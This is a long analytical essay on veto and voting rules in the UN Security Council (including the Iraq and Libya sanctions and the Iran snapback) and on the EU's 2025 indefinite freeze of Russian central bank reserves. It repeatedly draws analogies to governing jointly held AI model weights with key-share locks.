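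The four sponsors (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) answered in a joint statement, which France endorsed. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's early practice, includes the full text. The sponsors conceded that no single member could stop the Council from discussing a dispute. The Soviet Union had accepted this only after an American envoy appealed to Stalin in person. The sponsors insisted on keeping the veto over investigations, because an inquiry might start a chain of events that ended in enforcement.

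The sponsors also argued that the new rule was looser than the old one. Every member of the League of Nations Council had a veto. Under the Yalta formula, the five permanent members needed two more votes to act, and five of the six elected members could block a decision together. The sponsors' main argument was that the permanent members would carry most of the responsibility for keeping the peace, and nobody could expect them to act on a decision they had opposed.

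The statement ended with a further protection for the five permanent members. If Council members disagreed about whether a matter was procedural, the Council would decide by a vote that any of the five could veto. A permanent member could therefore block a finding that the matter was procedural, and then veto the proposal itself. Shared model weights would raise the same problem if the founders set one threshold for routine use and a higher one for anything else, because someone would have to decide whether each request was routine.

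Australia moved to exempt peaceful settlement from the veto and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, had told the other delegates that they could go home and report defeating the veto, but would also have to report tearing up the Charter, and had then torn up a copy in front of them. The conference accepted the Yalta formula by 30 votes to 2, again with 15 abstentions.

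The many abstentions suggest that states were resigned to the veto more than they agreed with it. They could accept it or have an organization that the United States and the Soviet Union would not join. The League of Nations, which the United States never joined, had shown how little such an organization could do. The smaller states did obtain a promise that the General Assembly would consider holding a conference to review the Charter after ten years, but that conference has never met.

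*Optimal voting rules for international organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2022) offers a more formal explanation. In its model, no outside authority can enforce a decision, so each country complies only if staying in the organization is worth more than defecting. Countries differ in how much compliance costs them, and they can't pay one another to go along. Under some conditions, the best arrangement is a council much like the real one, with permanent members who hold vetoes and rotating members who don't. The model supports the sponsors' claim that a decision the strongest states reject would not hold. It explains less about why the other states signed, because the "best" rule in the model is the one that is best for the founding powers alone.

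States have changed the Council's size and voting threshold once. According to *Veto Power in the Security Council* (2013), a 1963 amendment raised the number of elected members from six to ten and the required majority from seven votes to nine, while the five permanent members kept their vetoes.

### An abstention does not block

Read literally, Article 27 requires all five permanent members to vote yes, but the Council has applied it more loosely almost from the start. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) dates the change to April 1946, when the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Spain. Its representative pointed out that a no vote would have made adoption impossible, and the resolution passed. Dozens of similar cases followed. A permanent member's absence has not prevented adoption either. In June 1950, the Council voted to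 help defend South Korea while the Soviet Union was boycotting meetings over China's seat.

The International Court of Justice confirmed the practice of not treating abstentions as vetoes in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. South Africa, which was occupying the territory, argued that the Council's request for the opinion was invalid because permanent members had abstained. The Court answered that abstaining does not signify an objection, and that a permanent member only has to vote no to prevent a decision.

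Since the Council grew to fifteen members, a resolution has been able to pass without a yes vote from any of the five permanent members. Sievers and Daws cite Resolution 344, on a Middle East peace conference, which the ten elected members passed in December 1973 while four permanent members abstained and China did not vote. In January 2020, France was the only permanent member to vote for continuing aid deliveries into Syria.

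Resolution 1973 on Libya passed because a permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto. In March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Ten members voted in favour, none voted against, and Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained. Russia and China could have vetoed the resolution, but they were unwilling either to approve the intervention or to block it. Russia complained that the sponsors had not explained how they would enforce the resolution or what the limits on force would be, and China said it had given weight to the Arab League's request for a no-fly zone.

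A lock that needed key shares from all five permanent members would have stayed shut that day, because only three would have been in place. This difference between a vote and a lock is hard to remove by design. A holder could contribute its key share under protest, but this would have the same effect as a yes vote, and its own public might not accept the distinction.

Russia and China soon regretted abstaining on Libya. NATO's air campaign helped bring down Gaddafi, which they said went far beyond protecting civilians, but they could not withdraw the authorization. In the following months they vetoed two resolutions on Syria, and Russia cited Libya as a reason. A member that can't control how others use an asset after release has good reason to refuse the next request, even if it does not object to the request itself.

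### Iraq's oil money

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Resolution 661 banned nearly all trade with Iraq and set up a committee of all fifteen Council members to oversee the ban. Iraqis ran short of food and medicine. Resolution 986, of April 1995, let Iraq sell up to $1 billion of oil every 90 days. Buyers had to pay into an escrow account that the UN controlled, and the money could be spent only on purposes the resolution listed. At first 30 percent went to compensate victims of the invasion, and most of the rest paid for civilian supplies. Sales began in December 1996. The Council later raised the ceiling and then abolished it, and by 2003 Iraq had sold about $64 billion of oil under the programme.

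Iraq chose its own suppliers, but the committee could review a contract before the account paid for it. By long-established practice, sanctions committees decide by consensus (Sievers and Daws, 2015, *Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact*). Each elected member could therefore block a decision alone in the committee, a power it lacks in the Council under Article 27. Any member could put a contract on hold while it asked for more information, and a hold had no time limit.

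By mid-2002, contracts worth more than $5 billion were on hold. The United States had placed the great majority of the holds, and Britain most of the others. Both governments argued that Iraq could use items such as pumps, chemicals and electrical equipment for military purposes. UN officials complained that a hold on one component could leave a whole water or power project idle after the rest of the equipment had arrived. Placing a hold had almost no consequences for the member responsible, because it did not have to vote in public or persuade anyone else, and the people who went without clean water were not its citizens.

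The committee was much less alert to theft. In 2005 an independent inquiry under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, found that Iraq's government had collected about $1.8 billion through illegal surcharges on oil and kickbacks from suppliers. UN staff had warned the committee about dozens of contracts that looked overpriced, a common sign of a kickback, yet no member seems to have put one on hold for that reason. Britain and the United States did respond to the oil surcharges by refusing to approve the selling price until after the oil had been loaded, which left Iraq less room to underprice it. Although all fifteen members could guard the account, each watched for the dangers that mattered to its own government.

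In May 2002 the Council dealt with the backlog through Resolution 1409, which made approval the default. UN experts checked each contract against a long list of goods with possible military uses, and a contract with nothing on the list went ahead without the committee's approval. A single member could no longer block an ordinary purchase, even though the committee kept its consensus rule.

### Libya's frozen funds

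Resolution 1970 froze the assets of Gaddafi and close relatives in February 2011. Resolution 1973 extended the freeze to state institutions, including the central bank and the Libyan Investment Authority, the country's sovereign wealth fund. The assets stayed in banks around the world, and the Council instructed the states where those banks were to freeze them.

Resolution 1970 has two rules for releasing frozen money, with opposite defaults. For basic expenses such as food, rent and medical treatment, the state where the money is held notifies the sanctions committee and may release it unless the committee decides against this within five working days. Such a decision would in principle need all fifteen members, because the committee works by consensus. For extraordinary expenses, the committee has to approve the payment, so the same consensus rule lets one member stop it.

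That August, as the rebels entered Tripoli, the United States asked the committee to release $1.5 billion for humanitarian and other urgent needs. South Africa, then an elected member, refused because the African Union had not yet recognized the rebels' council as Libya's government. The United States then prepared a resolution for the full Council, where South Africa had one vote out of fifteen and no veto. South Africa dropped its objection within days, after the Americans removed a reference to the rebels' council from the request. The committee's unanimity rule let one member block a release only as long as nobody took the question to a body with a lower threshold. Designers of a shared lock would have to decide whether to allow such an appeal, which a purely cryptographic lock does not provide.

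In December 2011 the committee freed the central bank's assets, more than $30 billion of which were in the United States. By then no member had a reason to object. The Investment Authority has valued its own assets at close to $70 billion, and most of them have stayed frozen. Rival governments have fought over Libya for much of the time since, and the fund's managers have sometimes asked the Council to keep the freeze so that neither side could spend the money.

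As the Libyan Investment Authority's frozen bonds matured, the proceeds piled up as cash that earned little, and the rule against dealing in frozen assets also prevented anyone from managing them well. The Council did not let the Authority put idle cash into low-risk deposits and fixed-income securities until January 2025, when it adopted Resolution 2769 on condition that both the money and its earnings stayed frozen. Few people opposed the idea, but the Council took nearly fourteen years to approve it. The founders of a jointly held model would face a similar problem with maintenance, such as security patches or a move to new hardware, if every operation on the weights needed the same consent as using them.

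Control of the frozen assets also depended on the states where they were held. Belgium, where a large part of the fund's securities are held, treated the freeze as covering only the principal and let interest and dividends go to the Authority for several years. UN experts later concluded that these payments had breached the sanctions.

### The reverse veto

The freeze on Libya's fund has no end date, so ending it takes a new decision. If the Council votes on the matter, one permanent member can keep the money frozen even if the other fourteen members want to release it. The legal scholar David Caron described this effect in 1993 and called it the reverse veto. The veto, usually seen as a way to stop the Council from acting, can also stop it from ending or changing a measure it adopted without a time limit.

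Caron's main example was Iraq. The Security Council needed nine votes, with no permanent member voting against, to impose sanctions in 1990, and it needed the same to lift them. By the mid-1990s France and Russia wanted to reward Iraq for progress on disarmament. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. France and Russia could not have passed a resolution lifting the sanctions if the United States had vetoed it.

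The positions reversed in 2003, although the voting rule had not changed. After the invasion, the United States wanted the sanctions lifted so that Iraq could sell oil freely, while Russia at first insisted that UN inspectors certify Iraq's disarmament before the Council lifted them. Russia had argued for years for ending the sanctions, but its power to block their removal now gave it a say in what happened to Iraq. In May, Resolution 1483 ended the trade ban, wound up the oil programme and moved the remaining money to a new development fund, after the sponsors had made concessions on the UN's role.

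Caron thought the problem made states reluctant to let the Council act at all, since a member that agrees to a measure can't be sure it will ever end. The proposed remedy was for the original resolution to include either an expiry date or a special voting rule for ending the measure. The Council has often set expiry dates. In May 2000 it imposed a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which it let lapse a year later.

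An expiry date prevents a permanent member from keeping sanctions in place indefinitely by vetoing their removal, but it also lets a state under sanctions wait for a friendly permanent member to veto their renewal. The Council has to choose whether sanctions continue or lapse by default, and neither choice is neutral.

### The Iran snapback

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had to agree on what would happen to UN sanctions if the Security Council was deadlocked. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for an end to the sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore them if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to do so. Resolution 2231 therefore provided for a vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so that a veto would restore them.

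Any participant in the deal can notify the Council of what it believes to be significant non-performance by another. The Council must then vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must propose one. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.

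A permanent member that is also a participant can therefore restore the sanctions alone, by making the complaint and vetoing the resolution. In key-share terms, the number of members needed to restore sanctions fell from at least nine, with none of the five permanent members opposed, to one. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*, point out that the elected members matter too, because sanctions also return if the resolution gets fewer than nine votes.

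John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, warned in 2015 that the device could one day deprive the United States of its veto. Sievers and Daws reply that all five permanent members had to accept Resolution 2231 before the device could exist, and that any of them could veto a future resolution containing a similar one. They are right that the Charter veto remained intact, but Russia and China gave up theirs on this subject when they accepted the default, at a time when they had reason to expect the deal to last.

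The first attempt to use the clause failed. In August 2020 the United States, which had left the deal two years earlier, notified the Council that Iran was in breach. Thirteen of the fifteen members answered that the United States was no longer a participant because it had withdrawn. The Council's president took no action, the UN did not restore the sanctions, and most governments ignored an American announcement that they were back in force. The clause gave a single state a great deal of power, but other states and officials still had to agree on which states could use it.

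In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had never left the deal, triggered the clause again, as it was due to expire that October. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, four members voted in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The resolution was five votes short, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

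The default determined the outcome, because the same fifteen governments with the same opinions would have produced the opposite result if the nine had tried to restore the sanctions with an ordinary resolution. Nine votes are just enough to pass one, but China and Russia would surely have vetoed it, and the relief would have continued.

A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months to allow time for talks. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports the same count of four for, nine against and two abstentions. The UN restored the sanctions on 27 September, including a freeze on Iranian assets abroad.

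### Sanctions that two permanent members do not recognize

After the second vote, Russia's representative told the Council that there had been no snapback and would be none. Russia had argued that the three European governments could not invoke snapback because they were themselves violating the deal. China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal in 2018, and Iran called the procedure legally void. The United Kingdom answered that Resolution 2231 required only that a participant notify the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance.

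The British argument is stronger on the text. The clause depends on what a participant believes, and it does not require the Council to make a finding or the complaining state to have met its own obligations. The negotiators probably wrote it that way because somebody would have had to judge whether Iran was really in breach, and Russia or China could have blocked the judgment. But the lack of a test also made it easy for the losing side to call the outcome illegitimate, which matters because sanctions work only where states carry them out.

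The dispute has since moved to the bodies that enforce the sanctions. In June 2026 Russia tried to stop the Council from holding a meeting on the Iran sanctions committee. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, the Council voted 11 to 2 to go ahead, with China and Russia against and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* that three months later the United States proposed extending the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions, a few days after the International Atomic Energy Agency's board voted to refer Iran to the Council.

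That vote was also 11 to 2, with Russia and China again voting against and the same two states abstaining. This time the proposal failed because it was not procedural, so the two votes against it were vetoes. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) adds that the panel had never started work because members had not approved the experts the Secretary-General proposed a year earlier. The sanctions remained in force because they do not need renewal.

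One resolution had reversed the default for the sanctions but not for the panel of experts meant to monitor them. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported that the experts' mandate was due to end on 26 September. Extending it took an ordinary vote, so a member that could no longer block the sanctions could still prevent the UN from checking whether states obeyed them. France and its allies may now monitor the sanctions outside the UN, as a group of governments has done for North Korea since a Russian veto ended the UN's monitoring there in 2024.

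### Whom a veto serves

Each measure in the table needed a further decision that a single permanent member could block. The Council's cases differ more in what happened afterwards than in who could vote no.

| Measure | Question before the Council | If there is no decision | One veto helps a member that wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq trade ban, 1990 | End the ban? | The ban continues | The ban |
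| Libya asset freeze, 2011 | Release the funds? | The funds stay frozen | The freeze |
| Ethiopia and Eritrea arms embargo, 2000 | Renew the embargo? | The embargo ends | An end to the embargo |
| Iran sanctions relief, 2015 | Continue the relief? | Sanctions return | The sanctions |
| Iran expert panel, 2025 | Renew the mandate? | Monitoring ends | An end to monitoring |

Encrypted weights stay locked by default, so until they are first released, a single member's veto serves whoever prefers that nobody use the model. Suppose the members then agree to run the model in a shared data centre with no end date. If stopping it takes the same majority as starting it, one member with a veto can keep it running against the wishes of all the others. If they approve it for six months at a time, one such member can stop it by vetoing the renewal. They could also copy the Iran clause and let any member's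 complaint shut the model down unless the group votes to continue.

All of these versions could use the same key-share quorum, so a founding agreement that fixed only m and n would leave the most valuable part of the bargain unsettled. A shutdown clause would also work only if the weights had never left the shared machines. States can reimpose sanctions on Iran because the banks and ports are still there to enforce them, but a member that had copied the weights during the first six months could keep using them without a renewal.

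## European Union qualified majority voting and the frozen Russian reserves

Until December 2025, any one European Union government could have released the Russian central bank reserves frozen in the EU, about €210 billion, by refusing to renew the freeze. The EU then changed the rule so that the money stays frozen unless the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes releasing it and a large majority of member states vote in favor. The Iran clause reversed the effect of vetoes in the Security Council in a similar way, but all five permanent members had to accept it first, whereas the EU made its change over the objections of two members that had held a veto until then.

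### Fifteen states with 65 percent of the people

Ministers from the 27 member states vote on EU laws in the Council of the European Union. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, the Council adopts about 80 percent of EU legislation by qualified majority. This double majority requires votes in favour from at least 55 percent of the states (15 of 27), which must together have at least 65 percent of the EU's population. To limit the power of the largest states, a measure also passes if fewer than four states vote against it, however many people they represent.

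Under a key-share version of this rule, at least 15 states with at least 65 percent of the population could open the file, and so could any 24 states. For the 15-state rule, a dealer could write the key as the sum of two random numbers, so that opening the file would take both. (With the earlier prime of 17, a key of 5 could be 12 + 10.) Each state would get one share of the first number, and any 15 shares would recover it. The dealer would issue 10,000 shares of the second number by population, including 1,847 to Germany and 13 to Malta, and any 6,500 would recover it. To let any 24 states open the file, the dealer would also split the key itself into 27 equal shares, any 24 of which would recover it. The Council updates its population table every January, so someone would have to reissue the second number's shares each year.

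The 2026 table in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives Germany 18.47 percent of the population, France 15.18 and Italy 13.19. Together they have 46.84 percent, which leaves the other 24 states with 53.16 percent, well short of the 65 percent needed for a qualified majority. But a blocking minority must include at least four states, so the other 24 can still outvote the three unless a fourth state, even one as small as Malta, joins them.

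| States voting against | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France and Italy | 46.8 percent | Passes |
| Germany, France, Italy and Malta | 47.0 percent | Fails |
| Germany, France, Bulgaria and Malta | 35.2 percent | Fails |
| The 13 smallest states | 9.6 percent | Fails |
| Hungary and Slovakia | 3.3 percent | Passes |

The 13 smallest states can block a measure because the 14 others are too few to pass it. The rule is still fairly easy to satisfy. If every state decided its vote by tossing a coin, about one measure in eight would pass, compared with one in 39 in the Security Council.

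An abstention counts as a vote against, so the thresholds are measured against all 27 states and the whole EU population, just as a key-share quorum would be measured against all the shares. Under the treaty text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the required share of states rises from 55 to 72 percent, or 20 of 27, if the proposal does not come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief.

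### Where one state can still refuse

The member states have kept unanimity for matters they consider sensitive, including most foreign and security policy, taxation, the admission of new members and the EU's multi-year budget. Any one state can veto these decisions, but only by voting no, because an abstention does not prevent unanimity. Abstaining therefore helps to defeat a measure under qualified majority but lets it through under unanimity. On foreign policy, an abstaining government can also declare that the decision does not bind it. Such declarations block the decision only if the states making them include at least a third of the members and at least a third of the EU's population.

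A leader's absence can also allow a decision that requires unanimity to pass. In December 2023 Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, left the room while the other 26 leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine, which he opposed. If the decision had required key shares from all 27 leaders, his absence would have blocked it.

### Money that one state could have released

Central banks keep much of their foreign reserves in other countries' bonds. Russia's central bank held a large part of its reserves at Euroclear, a depository in Brussels that records who owns securities and collects the payments on them. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned transactions with the central bank's reserves. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, the bonds kept paying interest and gradually matured, but the central bank could not withdraw or reinvest the proceeds, so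 the cash piled up at Euroclear.

Euroclear holds about €185 billion of the central bank's €210 billion in the EU. Including assets that belong to private owners, it held €204 billion in sanctioned Russian assets in September 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026). The income has gone to Ukraine. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's frozen assets are Europe's hot topic once again*, the G7 countries agreed in October 2024 to lend Ukraine €45 billion and repay it from the profits that Euroclear earns on the cash.

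The freeze was a sanction and therefore a matter of foreign policy. It lasted six months at a time, and any of the 27 member states could block its renewal by voting against it. The smallest coalition that could release the assets was therefore one state. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the fear that a single veto would force the EU to return the assets to Russia.

No state ever vetoed a renewal, but Hungary threatened to, and the rule gave it a chance to bargain for concessions every six months. In January 2025, Orbán's government held out until a few days before the deadline, then agreed in return for an EU statement on energy security.

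Two proposals made the risk look worse in late 2025. A draft peace plan, reportedly written in Washington with Russian help, would have put some of the frozen money into American-led projects in Ukraine and the rest into a joint US-Russian fund. The Commission wanted Euroclear to lend the cash to the EU without interest, and the EU to lend it on to Ukraine, which would repay it only if Russia paid reparations. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ explained that the main danger was that the EU might have to return Russia's money before any reparations arrived. It was not sensible to lend the money for years if one government could make it repayable within six months.

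### The new default

On 12 December 2025 the Council of the EU adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* by 25 votes to 2, with Hungary and Slovakia against. The regulation prohibits any transfer of the assets of Russia's central bank and has no expiry date. The old sanctions can continue alongside it, but if a state refuses to renew them, the regulation still blocks transfers.

The regulation sets three conditions for ending the prohibition. Russia must stop its war against Ukraine and pay enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic harm to the EU, and its actions must have "objectively ceased" to pose a serious risk of severe difficulties to the EU's economy. The Commission must review the position every year, starting by 31 December 2026.

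Although the regulation says that the prohibition "shall cease to apply" when the conditions are met, which sounds automatic, the next paragraph requires the Council, on a proposal from the Commission, to amend the regulation to wind the prohibition down. Somebody has to decide whether Russia has paid enough, and it is hard to imagine Euroclear transferring €185 billion to Moscow based on its own interpretation of "objectively". In practice, the freeze will almost certainly end by a vote or because a court annuls it.

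The regulation does not specify the majority needed to end the freeze, so this depends on its legal basis, Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, under which the Council acts by qualified majority. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, therefore concludes that ending the freeze also requires a qualified majority.

| | Sanctions rule, until December 2025 | Regulation 2025/2600 |
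|---|---|---|
| If there is no decision | The freeze ends | The freeze continues |
| Who can release the money | Any one state, by voting against renewal | The Commission with 15 states that have 65 percent of the population, or with any 24 states |
| Who can block its release | Nobody, once one state has voted against renewal | The Commission; four or more states with over 35 percent of the population; any 13 states |
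| Effect of an abstention | Helps to keep the freeze | Helps to keep the freeze |

The Commission has no vote, but it alone can block release of the reserves because the Council needs a Commission proposal to end the freeze. The Council can request a proposal but cannot compel one, and it can amend a proposal only by unanimity.

The regulation also brings back a weaker form of the reverse veto, since a minority of states can now keep the reserves frozen indefinitely. Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Finland have 35.7 percent of the EU's population. If they thought Russia had paid too little, the money would stay frozen even if the other 21 governments wanted to release it.

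### Economic policy or foreign policy?

Article 122 lets the Council adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation" without a vote in the European Parliament. Governments wrote the article for emergencies and rarely used it at first. Kreilinger counts five regulations based on it between 2010 and 2022, then six in 2022 and 2023. Most of the six were about energy, and none of the regulations was a sanction.

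Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025), by Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp, argues that the regulation breaks the EU treaties. Article 40 of the Treaty on European Union keeps foreign policy separate from the EU's other powers, partly so that nobody can use those powers to escape the unanimity rule. When a measure could fall under either, the EU's judges look at its main purpose. Leichsenring and Popp think the purpose here was plainly foreign policy. The ban is almost identical to the sanction it backs up, and the Commission presented it as one step in a plan to finance Ukraine. They call it an open secret that the aim was to bypass Hungary and Slovakia. They sympathize with the policy and think the governments had no realistic alternative, but still consider the legal basis wrong.

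Bruno Striebel replied in the comments that Article 40 is ambiguous as it stands and that the Court of Justice has let the EU pursue foreign-policy aims under other powers. Leichsenring answered that this is allowed only if foreign policy is not the main aim.

In the regulation's preamble, the Council argues that money returned to Russia would pay for more sabotage, drone flights and cyberattacks inside the EU, which cost money and frighten investors. It argues that the money would also prolong the war, so member states would have to spend more on Ukraine, refugees and defence. Among other evidence, the Council reports that growth in the median member state in 2022 and 2023 averaged 1.9 percentage points a year less than the Commission had forecast. Support for households and firms facing high energy prices cost more than €365 billion, and by September 2025 the EU was sheltering 4.3 million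 people who had fled Ukraine.

These figures show that the war has damaged Europe's economy, but they are weak evidence that the freeze is an economic measure, because almost any policy towards a hostile neighbour could be justified in the same way. The conditions for ending the freeze, stopping the war and paying reparations, are also what one would demand in return for lifting a sanction. The critics therefore seem to have the stronger argument about the regulation's purpose. Judges might still decline to annul it, knowing that annulment could release €210 billion.

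Relabeling the freeze as an economic measure also made it easier to challenge. EU courts have only limited power to review foreign policy, but this limit does not protect economic regulations. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) reported in September that its lower court, the General Court, had applied the limit when it refused to review a decision on funds for Ukrainian military equipment. The General Court held that the decision involved political or strategic choices.

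Two challenges followed within months. Russia's central bank asked the EU's judges to annul the regulation (Global Sanctions, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026), and Hungary filed its own action (Austrian Parliament, *Case C-186/26 (Hungary v. Council)*, 2026). Leichsenring and Popp had thought that Russia was unlikely to win but that an outvoted member state could. Hungary's government has since changed, so its case may never reach a judgment.

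A separate case may show how broadly Article 122 can be used. In August 2025 the European Parliament decided to sue the Council over a defence loan scheme adopted under the same article, according to the Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*. It asked the judges to keep the loans in force while the case was pending, because it objected to being left out of the scheme's adoption, not to the loans themselves. Chieze, in *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE*, expects the Court to uphold the scheme and sees the case as a sign that emergency procedures are becoming normal.

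### The state where the money is

Belgium has one of the 27 votes and 2.63 percent of the EU's population. It voted for the regulation, but a week later it stopped the loan that the regulation was supposed to make possible.

The Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, feared that the loan would look like confiscation, that investors might move their money elsewhere, and that Russia might retaliate against Belgium first. He was prepared to go ahead if the EU protected Euroclear from lawsuits and from running out of cash, if the other members shared the cost of any claims, and if other countries holding Russian assets made similar commitments. The European Central Bank also worried about investors and declined to provide emergency cash to back the guarantees. The leaders ran out of time to agree on terms.

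Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta had attached a statement to the December vote asking for a less risky way to fund Ukraine. Those four states have 17.4 percent of the EU's population. Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia would have brought the total to 23.1 percent, still far below the 35 percent they needed to exceed to block a decision. Adding France would have taken it to 38.3 percent. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said publicly that Article 122 allowed a majority to decide on using the assets as well as on freezing them. Parts of the wider package needed unanimity, but there were probably enough votes to overrule Belgium on the central question.

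The other leaders did not try to outvote Belgium. EU heads of government normally settle such matters by consensus, and Belgium also had power beyond its vote because the others needed it to carry out the decision. Euroclear is a Belgian company under Belgian supervision, and if the operation went wrong, Euroclear's creditors and the Belgian state would be the first to suffer. A state that hosted the machines holding a jointly owned model would be in a similar position, even if it had only one key share out of 27.

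The lawsuits Belgium feared have been filed. The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026) reports that a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion in damages, and that in June Euroclear asked a Belgian court to block the ruling. Regulation 2025/2600 forbids anyone in the EU to enforce such a judgment, but it can't protect what Euroclear and its clients hold in Russia. In September, Russia's central bank challenged an EU regulation that prevents it from recovering the money, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026).

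In August 2026, Sweden, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain called for the EU to reconsider using the frozen Russian assets. Liboreiro (2026), in *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?*, describes a proposal by the commentator Hugo Dixon, the lawyer Lee Buchheit and Daleep Singh, a former Biden administration official. The EU would use Article 122 again, this time to move the money from Euroclear to a custodian of its own. Because the custodian would not be a company, it would need no home country for Russia to target. Russia's central bank would remain the nominal owner and could recover the money after paying reparations. As a precedent, the three cite the American order of March 2003 that moved $1.7 billion of Iraqi state assets into an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

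Karel Lannoo of the Centre for European Policy Studies also proposed a plan that would leave the principal intact. A special company would hold the assets and borrow against their income of about €4 billion a year, with guarantees from the European Stability Mechanism, the eurozone's rescue fund. Lannoo argued that collecting 27 national guarantees takes too long.

Belgian officials admitted that a new custodian would remove some of their objections, since Euroclear would no longer be at the centre of the dispute. The fear about investors would remain, because a foreign central bank deciding whether to keep its reserves in euros will care more about whether the EU takes them than about which institution in Brussels holds them.

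The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in September that the Commission was studying a separate entity to hold the assets. But in October De Wever told the Belgian parliament that the Commission would propose nothing new, according to The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (2026). Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026) reports that Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned in November that the Russian funds made up more than 80 percent of the company's balance sheet and that no amount of capital would let it survive their forced transfer. The freeze remained as the Council had left it a year earlier.

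### A veto the majority could not avoid

EU leaders agreed in December 2025 to borrow €90 billion on the markets and lend it to Ukraine, instead of funding a loan from Euroclear's cash. Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia opted out of paying towards it. Giumelli (2026) judges that the decision avoided the immediate legal and financial risks of confiscation but left the members divided over who should bear the cost.

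The loan still needed a guarantee from the EU's long-term budget, and all 27 states must agree to change that budget. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *EU support for Ukraine for 2026–2027* (2026), the European Parliament approved the package on 11 February 2026, but Hungary blocked the budget amendment on 23 February. Russian oil had stopped reaching Hungary and Slovakia in January after damage to a pipeline through Ukraine, and both governments were in a dispute with Kyiv about it. Michigan Public's *EU approves a $106 billion loan package to help Ukraine* (2026) reports that the EU approved the loan on 23 April, once the oil was flowing again. Although Hungary had opted out of the loan's cost, it could still veto the budget amendment, and it used that veto to get something unrelated to the loan.

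Kreilinger had warned in December that states overruled on the freeze might retaliate by vetoing other decisions. The pipeline is enough to explain Hungary's refusal, so the refusal is at best weak support for that prediction.

The loan is loosely tied to the frozen assets. Politis' *Russia's Central Bank Files Second Challenge at EU Court Over Frozen Assets* reports that Ukraine will repay it only after receiving reparations, and that the EU reserves the right to use the Russian money for the debt in the meantime. Russia's central bank has challenged that too.

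The governments that wanted to act on the freeze found a second legal route with a lower voting threshold. They had no such route for the budget guarantee, and one state delayed them for two months. Hungary's veto was equally absolute on paper in both cases, but its practical force depended on whether the majority could plausibly classify the decision as one that did not require unanimity.

The Commission chooses the legal basis for a proposal, the Council votes by whatever majority that basis requires, and a state that disagrees can go to court afterwards. EU members have no equivalent of the veto that the UN Security Council's permanent members hold over whether a question is procedural. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta evidently saw the danger, since their statement also said that the regulation should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. But they had voted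 for the regulation, and a statement in the minutes is not binding.

Before the freeze, in 2024, the other members had already decided to spend income from the Russian assets on weapons for Ukraine without giving Hungary a vote, on the ground that it had abstained from the earlier decision to collect the money. Aris (2025) reports in *Hungary sues EU over use of frozen Russian asset income* that Hungary sued over the loss of its vote.

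Member states can end a veto directly by changing the treaties or using the clauses that allow a switch to majority voting. In May 2026 Germany proposed deciding key questions by qualified majority and said that 12 countries agreed, according to Statement's *Germany Calls for End to EU Unanimity Rule* (2026). Such a change needs unanimity, so reinterpreting a power the majority already has will usually be quicker.

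Suppose, then, that an agreement on shared model weights required every member's consent to use the model but let a majority take emergency security measures. Moving the weights to another data centre might count as a security measure. Running the model to look for weaknesses in the members' own computer networks might also count, even though the majority would then be using the model without every member's consent. To keep its veto, a member would need a say over which rule applies to each request, or a lock that a majority could not open however it classified its decision.

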